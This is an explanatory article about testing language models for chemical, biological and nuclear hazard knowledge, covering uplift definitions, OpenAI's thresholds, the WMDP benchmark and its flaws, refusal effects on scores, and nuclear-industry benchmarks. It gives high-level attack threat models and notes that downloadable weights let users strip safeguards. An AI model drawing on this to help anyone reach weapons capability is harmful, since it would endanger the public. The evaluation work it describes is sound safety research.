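# Testing language models for expert knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological hazards

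## Why developers test models on dangerous subjects

Large language models are programs that learn to generate text from very large collections of writing. Before releasing a new one, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon test it for knowledge of biology, chemistry and often nuclear science that could help someone cause mass harm. The field is called CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many of the tests resemble university exams, with marks and a pass level. Developers want to learn from the marks whether a person who intends harm would get further with the model than without it.

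Test results began to affect releases in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, several developers released models that year with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 although its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's own limit. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence and called its safeguards for GPT-5 precautionary.

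### How the knowledge gets in

A general-purpose model acquires specialist knowledge mostly as a by-product of pre-training, the first stage of training. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and it gradually forms abstract features that represent the material and how its parts relate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the aim as a broad base of information. The examples include physics textbooks and laboratory protocols as well as recipes and football reports, so a model can learn enough reactor physics to help a student without separate training in the subject.

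Developers can try to keep the most dangerous material out of a model's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety document, lists removing "a highly targeted set of CBRN proliferation data" with little or no legitimate use as one of its precautions. A filter that narrow leaves most ordinary nuclear science and microbiology in place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a more ambitious attempt in biology. Rules and machine-learning classifiers flag documents that contain stand-ins for biothreat knowledge, and the researchers remove those documents before training to see whether the finished model durably lacks that knowledge.

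Any such filter has to separate hazardous knowledge from harmless knowledge in fields where the two overlap. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), they share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, and neither keyword rules nor coarse removal from a model's internal representations separates them. Uranium enrichment can produce both fuel for power stations and material for bombs. A vaccine laboratory needs to know why a virus culture failed, and so would someone growing a virus to cause harm. US law also groups the two kinds of knowledge together. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets, covers both the design of atomic weapons and the use of special nuclear material to produce energy, as quoted in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025).

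Knowledge of this kind is "dual-use". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats a model's capability as neutral and attributes the risk to the intentions and actions of its users. A developer that asks only whether a model knows nuclear engineering will find that it does but learn little about the danger, so the more useful question is a comparative one.

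### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using a model. Write p₀ for the chance that the person succeeds with the tools that already exist (search engines, libraries, forums) and p₁ for the chance with those tools and the model together. Then:

absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀

relative uplift = p₁ ÷ p₀

Relative and absolute uplift can rank the same cases differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a trained specialist's from 40% to 50%. The novice's chance grows tenfold but by only 0.09 percentage points, while the specialist's grows by a quarter, or 10 percentage points. Estimating expected harm also requires the number of people who try, because the expected number of additional successes is that number multiplied by the absolute uplift. Ten thousand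 novices would add nine successes, and twenty specialists would add two. Relative uplift alone cannot give this result, and it is unstable when the chance of success without the model is close to zero, as it may be for weapons of mass harm.

Developers have not settled on one meaning of "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that a paper from the research organisation RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the gain from one model version to the next. The GPT-4.5 system card, for example, reports a "9% uplift" over the earlier GPT-4o on a set of radiological and nuclear questions. That comparison involves no human users, so the gain is not uplift in the sense defined above.

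*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), written largely by researchers at Amazon, defines uplift as how much a model increases a non-expert's ability beyond what public tools alone provide. It calls the increase "material" if it is statistically significant and of meaningful size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a developer's threshold that uses the same term, because studies can measure uplift but the developer never stated how much would count as material.

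### OpenAI's "High" threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains the clearest published example of a counterfactual definition, which compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and the assistance is judged "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A model at this level needs strong safeguards before release.

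The 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. If developers compared each new model with the tools available a month earlier, including the previous model, many small improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any single release crossing the threshold. With a fixed baseline, the improvements accumulate, but the threshold also counts help a user could already get from a competitor's chatbot. OpenAI deals with that separately, by allowing itself under certain conditions to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. Researchers also cannot recreate the conditions of 2021 for a comparison group. In their own trial, Gupta and colleagues gave participants without the model a traditional search engine, which is probably about as close as one can get.

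The definition specifies what p₀ refers to but is much vaguer about the size of the gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the wording leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The objection seems right, and it matters because the two readings differ by a factor of ten thousand in absolute uplift, and the word "meaningful" does not indicate which is intended.

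The definition of "novice" also varies. Gupta and colleagues require chemistry participants to have passed at least one college-level course in the subject but not completed a degree in it. For nuclear scenarios, they set no minimum and allow at most two courses in nuclear science. A chemistry graduate would be excluded from the chemistry group but would arguably have the "basic relevant technical background" in OpenAI's definition. Two trials of the same model could therefore produce different results about how much it helps novices because they recruited different people.

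OpenAI has a separate level, "Critical", for a model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revised rules, distinguishes between amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and opening unprecedented ones. OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-4.5 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, but rated the risk as medium because such people already have much of the expertise they need. In the notation above, their p₀ is already high, so a model can add less. For a new threat, p₀ may be low even for an expert. Specialists still disagree about whether AI mainly makes capable attackers more efficient or mainly brings in people who had little knowledge before, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*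 lists this as an open question.

### Why evaluators use substitutes

To measure uplift directly, researchers would have to recruit people, give half of them the model, ask everyone to build a weapon and count the successes. This is too dangerous to do, and much of the milder research is legally risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons development, or publish what they find, risk inadvertently violating national security laws or the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons. A detailed published account of where a model helps would also be useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. In addition, governments classify much of the relevant data, particularly on how states use AI.

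Nuclear work is the most constrained. Information can be Restricted Data even if no government produced it, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) raises the possibility that, if a model can infer classified information, a person who receives nuclear secrets by prompting it could face criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act, though the legal questions would be new. A successful test could therefore put the tester at legal risk. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting. Partly for that reason, it moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories it tracks for every major release to a list of subjects for further research.

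Even a safe and legal version of the experiment would need a very large number of participants if success were rare. If a novice succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a trial with a few hundred participants will most likely record no successes in either group, and even a tenfold increase in the success rate would be very hard to detect.

Evaluators therefore use proxies, measurable stand-ins for the outcome, some of which are closer to practice than others. Multiple-choice questions, such as those in the public WMDP benchmark, are the least close. They test recall and are easy to mark, but they supply the right answer along with the wrong ones, which no real project does. Open questions are closer because the model must produce the answer itself, which a grader checks against a rubric. Troubleshooting tests are closer still. In ProtocolQA, which OpenAI uses, the question introduces an error into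 a published laboratory procedure, describes the bad result and asks for the fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company gives weight to such tests because it suspects that a main obstacle for novices is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing the work and seldom write down.

The most direct test is a trial in which some participants have the model and others don't. Only these trials measure the difference between p₁ and p₀, and even they use a substitute for the dangerous task. Participants may culture low-risk bacteria or synthesise a pharmaceutical, or they may write a plan that experts grade, as in the study by Gupta and colleagues. Because trials are slow and expensive, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its rules cover and uses laboratory studies and expert reviews, which it calls "deep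 dives", to check what the automated tests indicate.

A model can look like a specialist on one kind of test and unfit for laboratory work on another. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 answered 85% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. On open-ended troubleshooting it scored 18%, against a median of 42% for the scientists with doctorates who took the same test.

### What a model knows and what it will say

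A model may decline to answer questions on the written tests, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Most models therefore exist in at least two versions, a pre-mitigation model from before that training and a post-mitigation model from after it. Testing the pre-mitigation model comes closer to measuring knowledge, since the post-mitigation model's score also depends on how often it refuses.

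A model's refusals can hide what it knows, and they distort some tests far more than others. OpenAI gave the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions of GPT-4.5 a set of long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. The pre-mitigation version scored between 0% and 59%, depending on the stage, and the post-mitigation version scored 0% on all five because it refused. Refusal training had changed what the model would write, but this is no evidence that it had removed the underlying knowledge. On the WMDP biology questions, the two versions scored similarly, at 83% and 85%, presumably because a short multiple-choice question seldom looks like a request for help with a weapon.

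OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could extract. When a test uses the ordinary version, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives a cautious upper bound. This adjustment moved GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, from below the expert baseline to above it. On 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, OpenAI recorded a raw score of 63.33% and an adjusted score of 90.00%, compared with an expert baseline of 80%. The two scores differ by 16 questions, and the model's true level of knowledge could lie anywhere between them.

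Models are worth testing both with safeguards (post-mitigation) and without them (pre-mitigation). The post-mitigation score better reflects what an ordinary user encounters. The pre-mitigation score matters if the safeguards fail or if anyone can download the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), because users can then remove many of the safeguards.

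## How questions about hazardous knowledge are written

Anyone who writes a public test of hazardous knowledge has to decide how much of that knowledge to publish. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the source of the biology questions on which GPT-4.5 scored 85%, is a well-documented example. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, led the project. According to Time, more than 20 specialists in biosecurity, chemical weapons and cybersecurity worked with them.

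At the time, developers kept most of their tests for dangerous capabilities private, so outside researchers could not use them. Each test also covered only a few routes to harm, so a model could do badly on it and still be useful to an attacker who took another route. Li and colleagues wanted a broad test that anyone could download and run. They also wanted to measure "unlearning", the removal of knowledge from a trained model, and this second purpose influenced which questions they asked.

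The current version has 3,668 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop, or about $55 a question. Biology accounts for 1,273 of them and chemistry for 408. The remaining 1,987, more than half, are about cybersecurity, which is not part of CBRN.

The first release of WMDP had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, and the later version has 3,668. Some developers kept using the older biology set. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-4.5 on 1,520 biology questions while citing the later total. Amazon used the current sets of 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). Two developers can therefore report "WMDP biology" scores from sets that differ by 247 questions. The effect on scores is probably small. Li and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored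 65.5% in results that appear to date from the first release and 63.7% in the revised results.

### From threat model to question

The experts began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take and where a language model might help. The biological threat model starts with the idea for an attack, continues with the usual bioengineering cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and ends with release. In the chemical one, the attacker obtains materials, makes the substance, purifies and checks it, moves it undetected and uses it. The experts then wrote questions that someone at each stage might need to answer.

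The writers also use a threat model to decide where to concentrate. Most of the biology questions concern agents that could spread from person to person, because Li and colleagues expect most of the new risk from biotechnology to come from such agents. In cybersecurity, the writers put particular effort into the stage where an attacker finds a weakness and writes code to exploit it. That stage often takes the most skill, and once someone has packaged the code, much less skilled people can use it.

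A common objection to such testing is that attackers lack equipment and materials more than they lack knowledge. Li and colleagues give three replies, all about biology. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may remove the physical obstacles. Some knowledge helps people get around them, for example by exploiting gaps in the screening of DNA orders. And a person who knows about more dangerous agents could do more damage even if the obstacles remain. The second reply seems the strongest, since it makes acquiring equipment and materials partly a matter of knowledge, whereas the first depends on a forecast. The first would also be weaker for nuclear weapons because, as OpenAI points out, fissile material and enrichment plants are expensive, tightly controlled and hard to hide.

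Every question has four possible answers, so a computer can mark the test and a model that guesses at random will score about 25%. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality, but later researchers found many questions whose wrong answers give away the correct one. A specialist can miss this fault while confirming that the correct answer is right.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest answer is the correct one in 42% of the biology questions, so someone who knew no biology could beat chance by 17 percentage points by always picking it. Options such as "All of the above" are also correct most of the time. The researchers gave Gemma-2b-it, a small model from Google, each question with its answers in all 24 possible orders, which nearly eliminates lucky guesses. The model answered 172 questions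 correctly in every order. For 39 of those, it still did so when shown only the answers, without the question.

*Deep Ignorance* ran a similar check with three models and found 405 biology questions, or 32% of the set, that all three answered correctly without seeing the question. If the three had guessed independently, they would all have been right on about 20. Some of the excess may come from real knowledge, because a model can sometimes recognise the only true statement among four. Some may also come from memory of the test, which has been public since 2024. The paper treated all 405 as open to shortcuts and kept the other 868 as a more robust version of the test.

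### Close to the hazard

Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels of hazard: green, yellow and red. Green is general science that a model ought to keep, such as the fact that mitochondria supply a cell with energy. Red is knowledge that would directly enable an attack, such as a recipe for a biological weapon. Yellow lies between them and includes expert-level virology and research into software vulnerabilities. WMDP consists of yellow questions, and Li and colleagues use a model's answers to estimate how much red knowledge it has.

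For this estimate to work, each yellow question has to stand in some definite relation to the red knowledge. Li and colleagues name three such relations:

- A **precursor** is something a person learns or does on the way to the hazard. Their example is published research on enhancing pathogens, which comes before the development of new viruses.
- A **neighbour** belongs to the same topic but is less dangerous. Questions about making or obtaining chemicals range from harmless to very sensitive, so the writers chose some that lie near the boundary.
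- A **component** is one part of a dangerous whole. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and a question can deal with any one of these alone. The writers preferred components with mainly offensive uses, because defenders also need to know about the others.

These relations support inferences of different strength. If a precursor is truly necessary, a model that lacks it must also lack whatever depends on it, but a model that has it may not know what depends on it. Similarly, a model that lacks one component must lack the whole, but a model that knows every component may not be able to put them together. Neighbours are weaker evidence because a model can know the dangerous fact without knowing the neighbouring one. Models that know one have usually known the other, presumably because both come from the same kinds of text. But if a company removed only the most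 dangerous documents from its training data, as OpenAI says it did for a narrow set of proliferation material, its model could score highly on questions about neighbouring facts and still lack the hazardous knowledge.

### Removing sensitive questions

Li and colleagues checked questions for danger separately from quality. They first asked specialists to flag any question that seemed sensitive under the specialists' own view of the risks, and immediately dropped every flagged question. The boundary between yellow and red must therefore have depended somewhat on who was reading. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts judged every question in those subjects for sensitivity.

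In the last step, the team assessed the benchmark against two sets of US export-control rules, with help from outside lawyers. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology, and the Export Administration Regulations cover many goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Both can apply to technical information as well as physical goods, and people in any country can read a file on a public website.

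The reviewers removed 122 biology questions from WMDP as too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues kept these as a private set and tested Zephyr-7B on both the private and public questions, before and after applying their unlearning method. The model's accuracy on the two sets was similar both times, and the team concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It does suggest that removing the 122 questions weakened the public test only a little, since a model's public score would have predicted its private one. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the private questions came from the same project and threat models as the public ones. Both tests are also written exams, the private one somewhat more sensitive, so the experiment doesn't show whether either predicts what a person could do with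 the model's help.

### The cost in validity

The earlier choice of topics is a larger limitation. Li and colleagues selected areas of biology that they thought unlikely to add significant risk if published. For the "build" stage, they describe the material as mostly knowledge "a low-skilled actor can readily obtain through routine online sources". This makes the questions safe to publish but weaker as evidence of uplift, because a correct answer gives information that such a person could already have looked up. The model may still help by explaining the material or saving time, but a multiple-choice question cannot measure that.

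Coverage is also thin for the most dangerous stage, the release of a biological agent. Those questions come mainly from the history of weapons programmes and terrorism, and Li and colleagues deliberately added nothing on the release of pandemic pathogens. Many biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, a weakness they acknowledge. A model that has memorised a sentence from one of those papers may do as well as one that understands the subject.

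Later users and critics of WMDP describe it in similarly modest terms. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes it as a test of "dual-use conceptual knowledge", and Amazon uses it to measure recall. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) says it mainly measures knowledge acquisition rather than the ability to carry out a procedure. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, compare many of the questions to a science quiz and suggest that the link with unlearning may be the reason. This is plausible, because researchers testing whether a method has removed a topic from a model need questions about that topic, and it matters much less whether those questions resemble an attacker's tasks.

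Developers can ask about more dangerous material if they keep the questions private. OpenAI did this with the long-form questions on biological threats that it wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. Even before refusal training, GPT-4.5 did much worse on these questions than on WMDP biology. Part of that gap must come from the format, because only WMDP gives answers to choose from. The two scores therefore cannot be used to work out how much the more sensitive content adds to the difficulty.

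Private tests have a different validity problem, because outsiders cannot find their faults. Researchers discovered the telltale long answers in WMDP only because they could download it. Ho and Berg find that readers have to take most private biological evaluations on trust, because developers publish so little about the questions and marking. A sensible compromise would be to publish the safer questions and let a few trusted outside groups examine the rest. The 122 withheld questions come close to this, but the team that wrote the benchmark also ran the comparison.

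### No nuclear questions

WMDP covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues open their paper with the White House's 2023 executive order on AI and list chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons among its concerns, but they do not explain why their benchmark leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. The Center for AI Safety does not explain the omission in its launch announcement or in its *AI Safety Newsletter #32*, which describes the project for general readers. Amazon and Ho and Berg do not explain it in their later accounts of the test either.

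A WMDP score, high or low, is not evidence about a model's nuclear knowledge, because Li and colleagues built the chemistry questions around chemical weapons and explosives and had no nuclear threat model. Amazon's description could lead a reader to think otherwise, since it lists "radiochemical separations", a subject with nuclear uses, among the topics of the biology and chemistry questions. A few chemistry questions may touch on that subject.

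Gupta and colleagues drew up a nuclear threat model for their 2026 trial with human participants, and it is narrower than their chemical and biological one. In the chemical and biological model, the attacker chooses an agent and a target, acquires resources, then produces, weaponises and deploys the agent. The nuclear model leaves out those last three steps. Instead, the attacker transports the acquired resources and crosses an international border, a scenario the researchers based on real cases. Questions written from this model would deal largely with smuggling and require little knowledge of reactor physics or weapons design.

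## Public tests of nuclear engineering knowledge

OpenAI's own nuclear questions fill part of the gap in WMDP. In early 2025 the company reported results on two multiple-choice sets in the system cards for o3-mini (a small model trained to reason step by step), GPT-4.5, and deep research, a product that searches the web and writes reports. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a doctorate in nuclear engineering, wrote both sets. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the questions do not appear anywhere online, so deep research could not look up the answers.

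### OpenAI's two question sets

The larger set has 222 nuclear engineering questions and emphasizes subjects relevant to nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Some subjects, such as reactor physics and radiation detection, are part of any degree course in the field. Others, such as the theft of nuclear material and the physics of weapons, are more relevant to misuse.

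The smaller set has 87 harder questions. OpenAI describes their content as unclassified but potentially sensitive. Answering them requires expert and tacit knowledge, connecting different fields, and doing additional calculations. Multiple-choice questions can test tacit knowledge only indirectly, because the question writer has already put the knowledge into words.

This set covers both radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear weapons, which cause one. OpenAI mentions nine topics but lists ten, and only two of the ten deal specifically with enrichment or nuclear explosives. Most of the others concern radioactive sources, devices that disperse them, or sabotage. A model could therefore do well on the set while knowing little about nuclear weapons. The distinction matters in practice because Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift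 only in the radiological part of their trial.

OpenAI compares its models with human experts on several biology tests but mentions no such comparison for the nuclear sets. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell whether 74% on the harder set is what a good student or a senior weapons inspector would score. OpenAI also doesn't describe any check by a second specialist, whereas at least two experts reviewed every WMDP question.

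### The scores from early 2025

The text of the cards gives exact scores only for deep research and describes the other models by comparison. The table combines these comparisons with one from OpenAI's earlier card for o1, its first full reasoning model.

| Model | General set (222 questions) | Expert set (87 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 54% (inferred) | 9 points below GPT-4.5 |
| o1 | about 74% (inferred) | about 10 points above o3-mini |
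| o3-mini | about the same as o1 | about 10 points below o1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about the same as o3-mini | 9 points above GPT-4o |
| Deep research | 77% | 74% |

OpenAI reported that deep research scored 3% higher than o1 on the general set, and that o1 scored 20% higher than GPT-4o. The inferred scores come from subtracting these differences. OpenAI seems to mean percentage points, because subtracting the differences it reported on a virology test from two different models' scores gives 41% for GPT-4o both times.

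On the general set, every model except GPT-4o scored in the mid-seventies. OpenAI built these models in quite different ways, so the similar scores may mean that the questions they missed are much harder than the rest or that some of those questions are faulty. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right. Web access did not help much. Deep research could search while it answered, yet it beat o1 by only about seven questions, and some of that lead may exist because OpenAI built it on a newer model.

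The expert set separated the models better. o3-mini matched o1 on general nuclear engineering but fell about ten points behind on the expert questions, probably because a small model can reason through standard problems but has less room to store obscure facts. The 9-point gain of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, is only about eight questions, so part of it could be due to chance.

OpenAI also ran a test of o3-mini that was closer to real use. Ten radiological and nuclear experts held free-form conversations with the pre-mitigation model and looked for places where it could help someone create a weapon. The experts had first learned the company's four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical) and taken a 20-question quiz on them. They rated 61 of the 123 conversations low, 54 medium and 8 high. Additional expert reviewers lowered all eight high ratings. When OpenAI gave the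 prompts from those eight conversations to the post-mitigation model, it mostly refused, and every response was rated low.

These conversations are more informative than the multiple-choice scores because the experts could ask follow-up questions and see whether the model could go further. But the experts did not compare the model with a search engine or a library, so their ratings measure how useful it seemed rather than how much it added to those sources. The system cards for deep research and GPT-4.5 describe no similar exercise.

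For all three products, OpenAI concluded from the unclassified information it had that the product "cannot meaningfully assist in the development of radiological or nuclear weapons". For o3-mini, it limited this conclusion to the post-mitigation model. It added that it had used no US classified information or Restricted Data, so it could not properly assess some steps in weapons development. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Department of Energy's involvement.

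The scores do little to support this conclusion. OpenAI did not state a score on either set above which it would have reached a different conclusion. It also used nearly the same wording for a model that scored ten points below o1 on the expert set and for one that answered about three-quarters of that set correctly. The conclusion seems to depend more on how hard it is to obtain fissile material, which OpenAI mentions in the cards as context.

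No later scores on either set seem to be public, from OpenAI or any other company. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risk for every major release in April 2025, which probably explains much of the lack of new scores. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports biology capabilities well above human expert baselines but states, "We do not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities." The figures from early 2025 are for models several generations older than GPT-6 Astra, and a current model would probably do better on both sets.

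### Tests for the nuclear industry

The nuclear industry and the national laboratories test models for a different reason, to find out whether engineers can rely on the answers. In *Nuclear QA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023), a team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory introduced a test of 100 questions written by subject experts. The team rejected software that extracts questions from text because the results were poor, and did not trust the general public to write questions in such a technical field. The questions are divided almost evenly between easy, medium and hard. Three-quarters can be answered in a few words, and the rest need a longer explanation.

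An expert marked every answer on a scale from 5 (correct) to 1 (nonsensical or off-topic). Acharya and colleagues had tried automatic marking and found that it misjudged simple errors. A program that compares text might give half marks for "H" as the symbol for helium, although H is hydrogen. A program that compares numbers might accept 7.99 as the atomic number of oxygen, although atomic numbers are whole numbers.

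Acharya and colleagues tested four small models. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, answered 27 questions correctly, Galactica 16, Flan-T5 13 and UnifiedQA 5. Flan-T5 had the highest average mark, 3.09 against 2.90 for Llama 2, because half its answers were wrong but on the right topic. The team therefore ranked the models by correct answers, which was surely the right choice, since a wrong answer is no use to an engineer even if it is on topic.

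Some of the failures were strange. Llama 2 invented online conversations about the question, using the usernames of real people on Twitter. It also made up multiple-choice options, sometimes all wrong, and picked one. Galactica sometimes replaced the question with a different one and answered that. These are mostly failures to behave like an assistant, and they make it hard to tell how much nuclear science the models knew. Acharya and colleagues called the models state of the art but did not include GPT-4, which had come out seven months earlier. The best score of 27 was probably well below what the strongest models of 2023 could have achieved.

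A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory has since produced a much larger test. Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026), in *NuclearQAv2*, describe 1,239 question-answer pairs, all based on John Lamarsh's university textbook *Introduction to Nuclear Engineering*:

- The 750 **yes-or-no questions** test facts. Experts wrote some of them, and Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, generated the rest from the text of the book.
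- The 206 **numeric questions** come from the book's exercises and require calculation. The team accepts any answer within 15% of the reference value.
- The 283 **verbal questions** ask for a term or short phrase. Llama 3 70B generated these too, and a language model judges whether the answer means the same as the reference.

People then screened the generated questions by hand and removed incomplete or ambiguous ones. The team ran each of nine models three times and averaged the results, shown here as percentages of correct answers:

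| Model | Yes or no | Numeric | Verbal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 79.9 | 72.3 | 81.0 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 80.2 | 66.5 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B (NVIDIA) | 79.2 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 73.1 | 67.0 | 74.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 76.0 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 71.7 | 47.1 | 48.7 | 62.4 |
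| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 57.0 | 58.4 | 70.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 38.3 | 3.1 | 51.6 | 35.5 |

Yuchi and colleagues conclude that the leading models are fairly mature at recalling facts and that calculation remains harder for many models. The first conclusion looks doubtful after correcting for guessing. A model that knows a fraction k of the yes-or-no answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 80% implies that it knows only 60%. Guessing barely helps on the numeric questions, where gpt-oss-120B scored 79%. By this measure, the strongest models did worse on facts than on calculation.

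Faulty questions could also explain the yes-or-no results. The top four models scored within one percentage point of each other, which is consistent with most of them failing on the same faulty questions. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that using an older model to generate questions may have lowered their quality. To test this explanation, they would need experts to check the questions that all four models got wrong.

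Some of the low scores probably have little to do with nuclear engineering. Mistral 7B got 38% on questions where random guessing would get about 50%. The test requires only an answer in a particular typeset box, so a model that does not follow this format may lose marks for correct answers. The sample numeric prompt also tells the model to give only the number, without reasoning. This disadvantages any model that does not work through the steps before it begins its reply, and may be why GPT-5.2 did no better at calculation than the much older GPT-4o.

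### A reactor operator's exam

A test with an official pass mark avoids having to decide what counts as a good score. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) uses exams that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set for prospective reactor operators. Each exam has 50 multiple-choice questions on plant components, reactor theory and thermodynamics, some with diagrams. Candidates need 80% to pass, with no rounding up. The benchmark draws on all 14 exams from the March sittings between 2015 and 2021, seven for each of the two main US reactor types, which gave 697 usable questions.

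The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google that runs on a single workstation. They chose a model of this size because power companies are often not allowed to send plant documents to an outside provider. Without help, the model answered 51.94% of the questions correctly and passed none of the exam papers.

The researchers then trained the model on 3,577 other questions from the NRC's question banks, with step-by-step explanations written by a stronger Google model. They also let it retrieve passages from Department of Energy handbooks during the exam. The best version passed 8 of the 14 papers and answered 79.77% of all questions correctly. Most of the improvement came from the training.

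This probably overestimates what the model learned. The NRC took 40 of the 50 questions on each exam directly from its question banks, adapted five from bank questions and wrote five new ones. Hwang and colleagues removed exact copies of the exam questions from the training material, but not the originals of the adapted questions. The model was also trained on thousands of questions in the same style by the same examiner. Human candidates could prepare in much the same way, so the comparison with them is fair in that respect.

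Passing every paper of the exam would not qualify a model to run a reactor, because the exam covers only general principles and contains nothing on emergency procedures. A human candidate also has to pass a written exam about the particular plant and an operating test. Hwang and colleagues therefore limit their claims to general knowledge and propose the model as an aid to a licensed operator.

### The Idaho project

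Nuclear plants are buying AI largely to search documents, and none of these tests resembles that work. According to Nuclear Engineering International, plants and laboratories hold decades of operating logs, maintenance records and engineering drawings, many of them as scanned files. In September 2025 Atomic Canyon, a Californian nuclear AI company, announced that it would build a test for this kind of work with Idaho National Laboratory. Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025) describes a suite of tests for language models and for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a model answers from them.

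The design has a clear advantage over NuclearQAv2 because it can test whether a model uses a source correctly as well as what it remembers. Atomic Canyon promised to release all the data, marking criteria and software under open licences. It planned to assemble the datasets, define the tasks and write a technical summary within six months, a period that ended in March 2026. No benchmark or scores from the project seem to be public yet.

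The company's product has moved faster, and in August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched a virtual assistant for commercial nuclear plants (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026). This gives the company a commercial interest in how the industry's standard test turns out. The laboratory's involvement helps guard against bias, and open publication would help more, because competitors could then look for questions that favour Atomic Canyon's software.

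### Competence or warning

The industry's tests and OpenAI's cover many of the same topics. Both include reactor physics and uranium enrichment. Enrichment is the subject of a sample question in NuclearQAv2 and of some of OpenAI's general questions. The institutions involved overlap too. The nonproliferation research office of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, helped pay for NuclearQA. Inspectors who check nuclear facilities for signs of a weapons programme need to understand enrichment at least as well as fuel plant operators do.

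The same correct answer has a different meaning in each family of test. Hwang and colleagues would treat a score of 80% as evidence that a model might be fit to assist an operator, whereas OpenAI treats a high score on the 222 general questions as a reason to look more closely at misuse. A developer that trains a model to serve the nuclear industry will probably raise both scores, and the general questions cannot show whether the increase is desirable.

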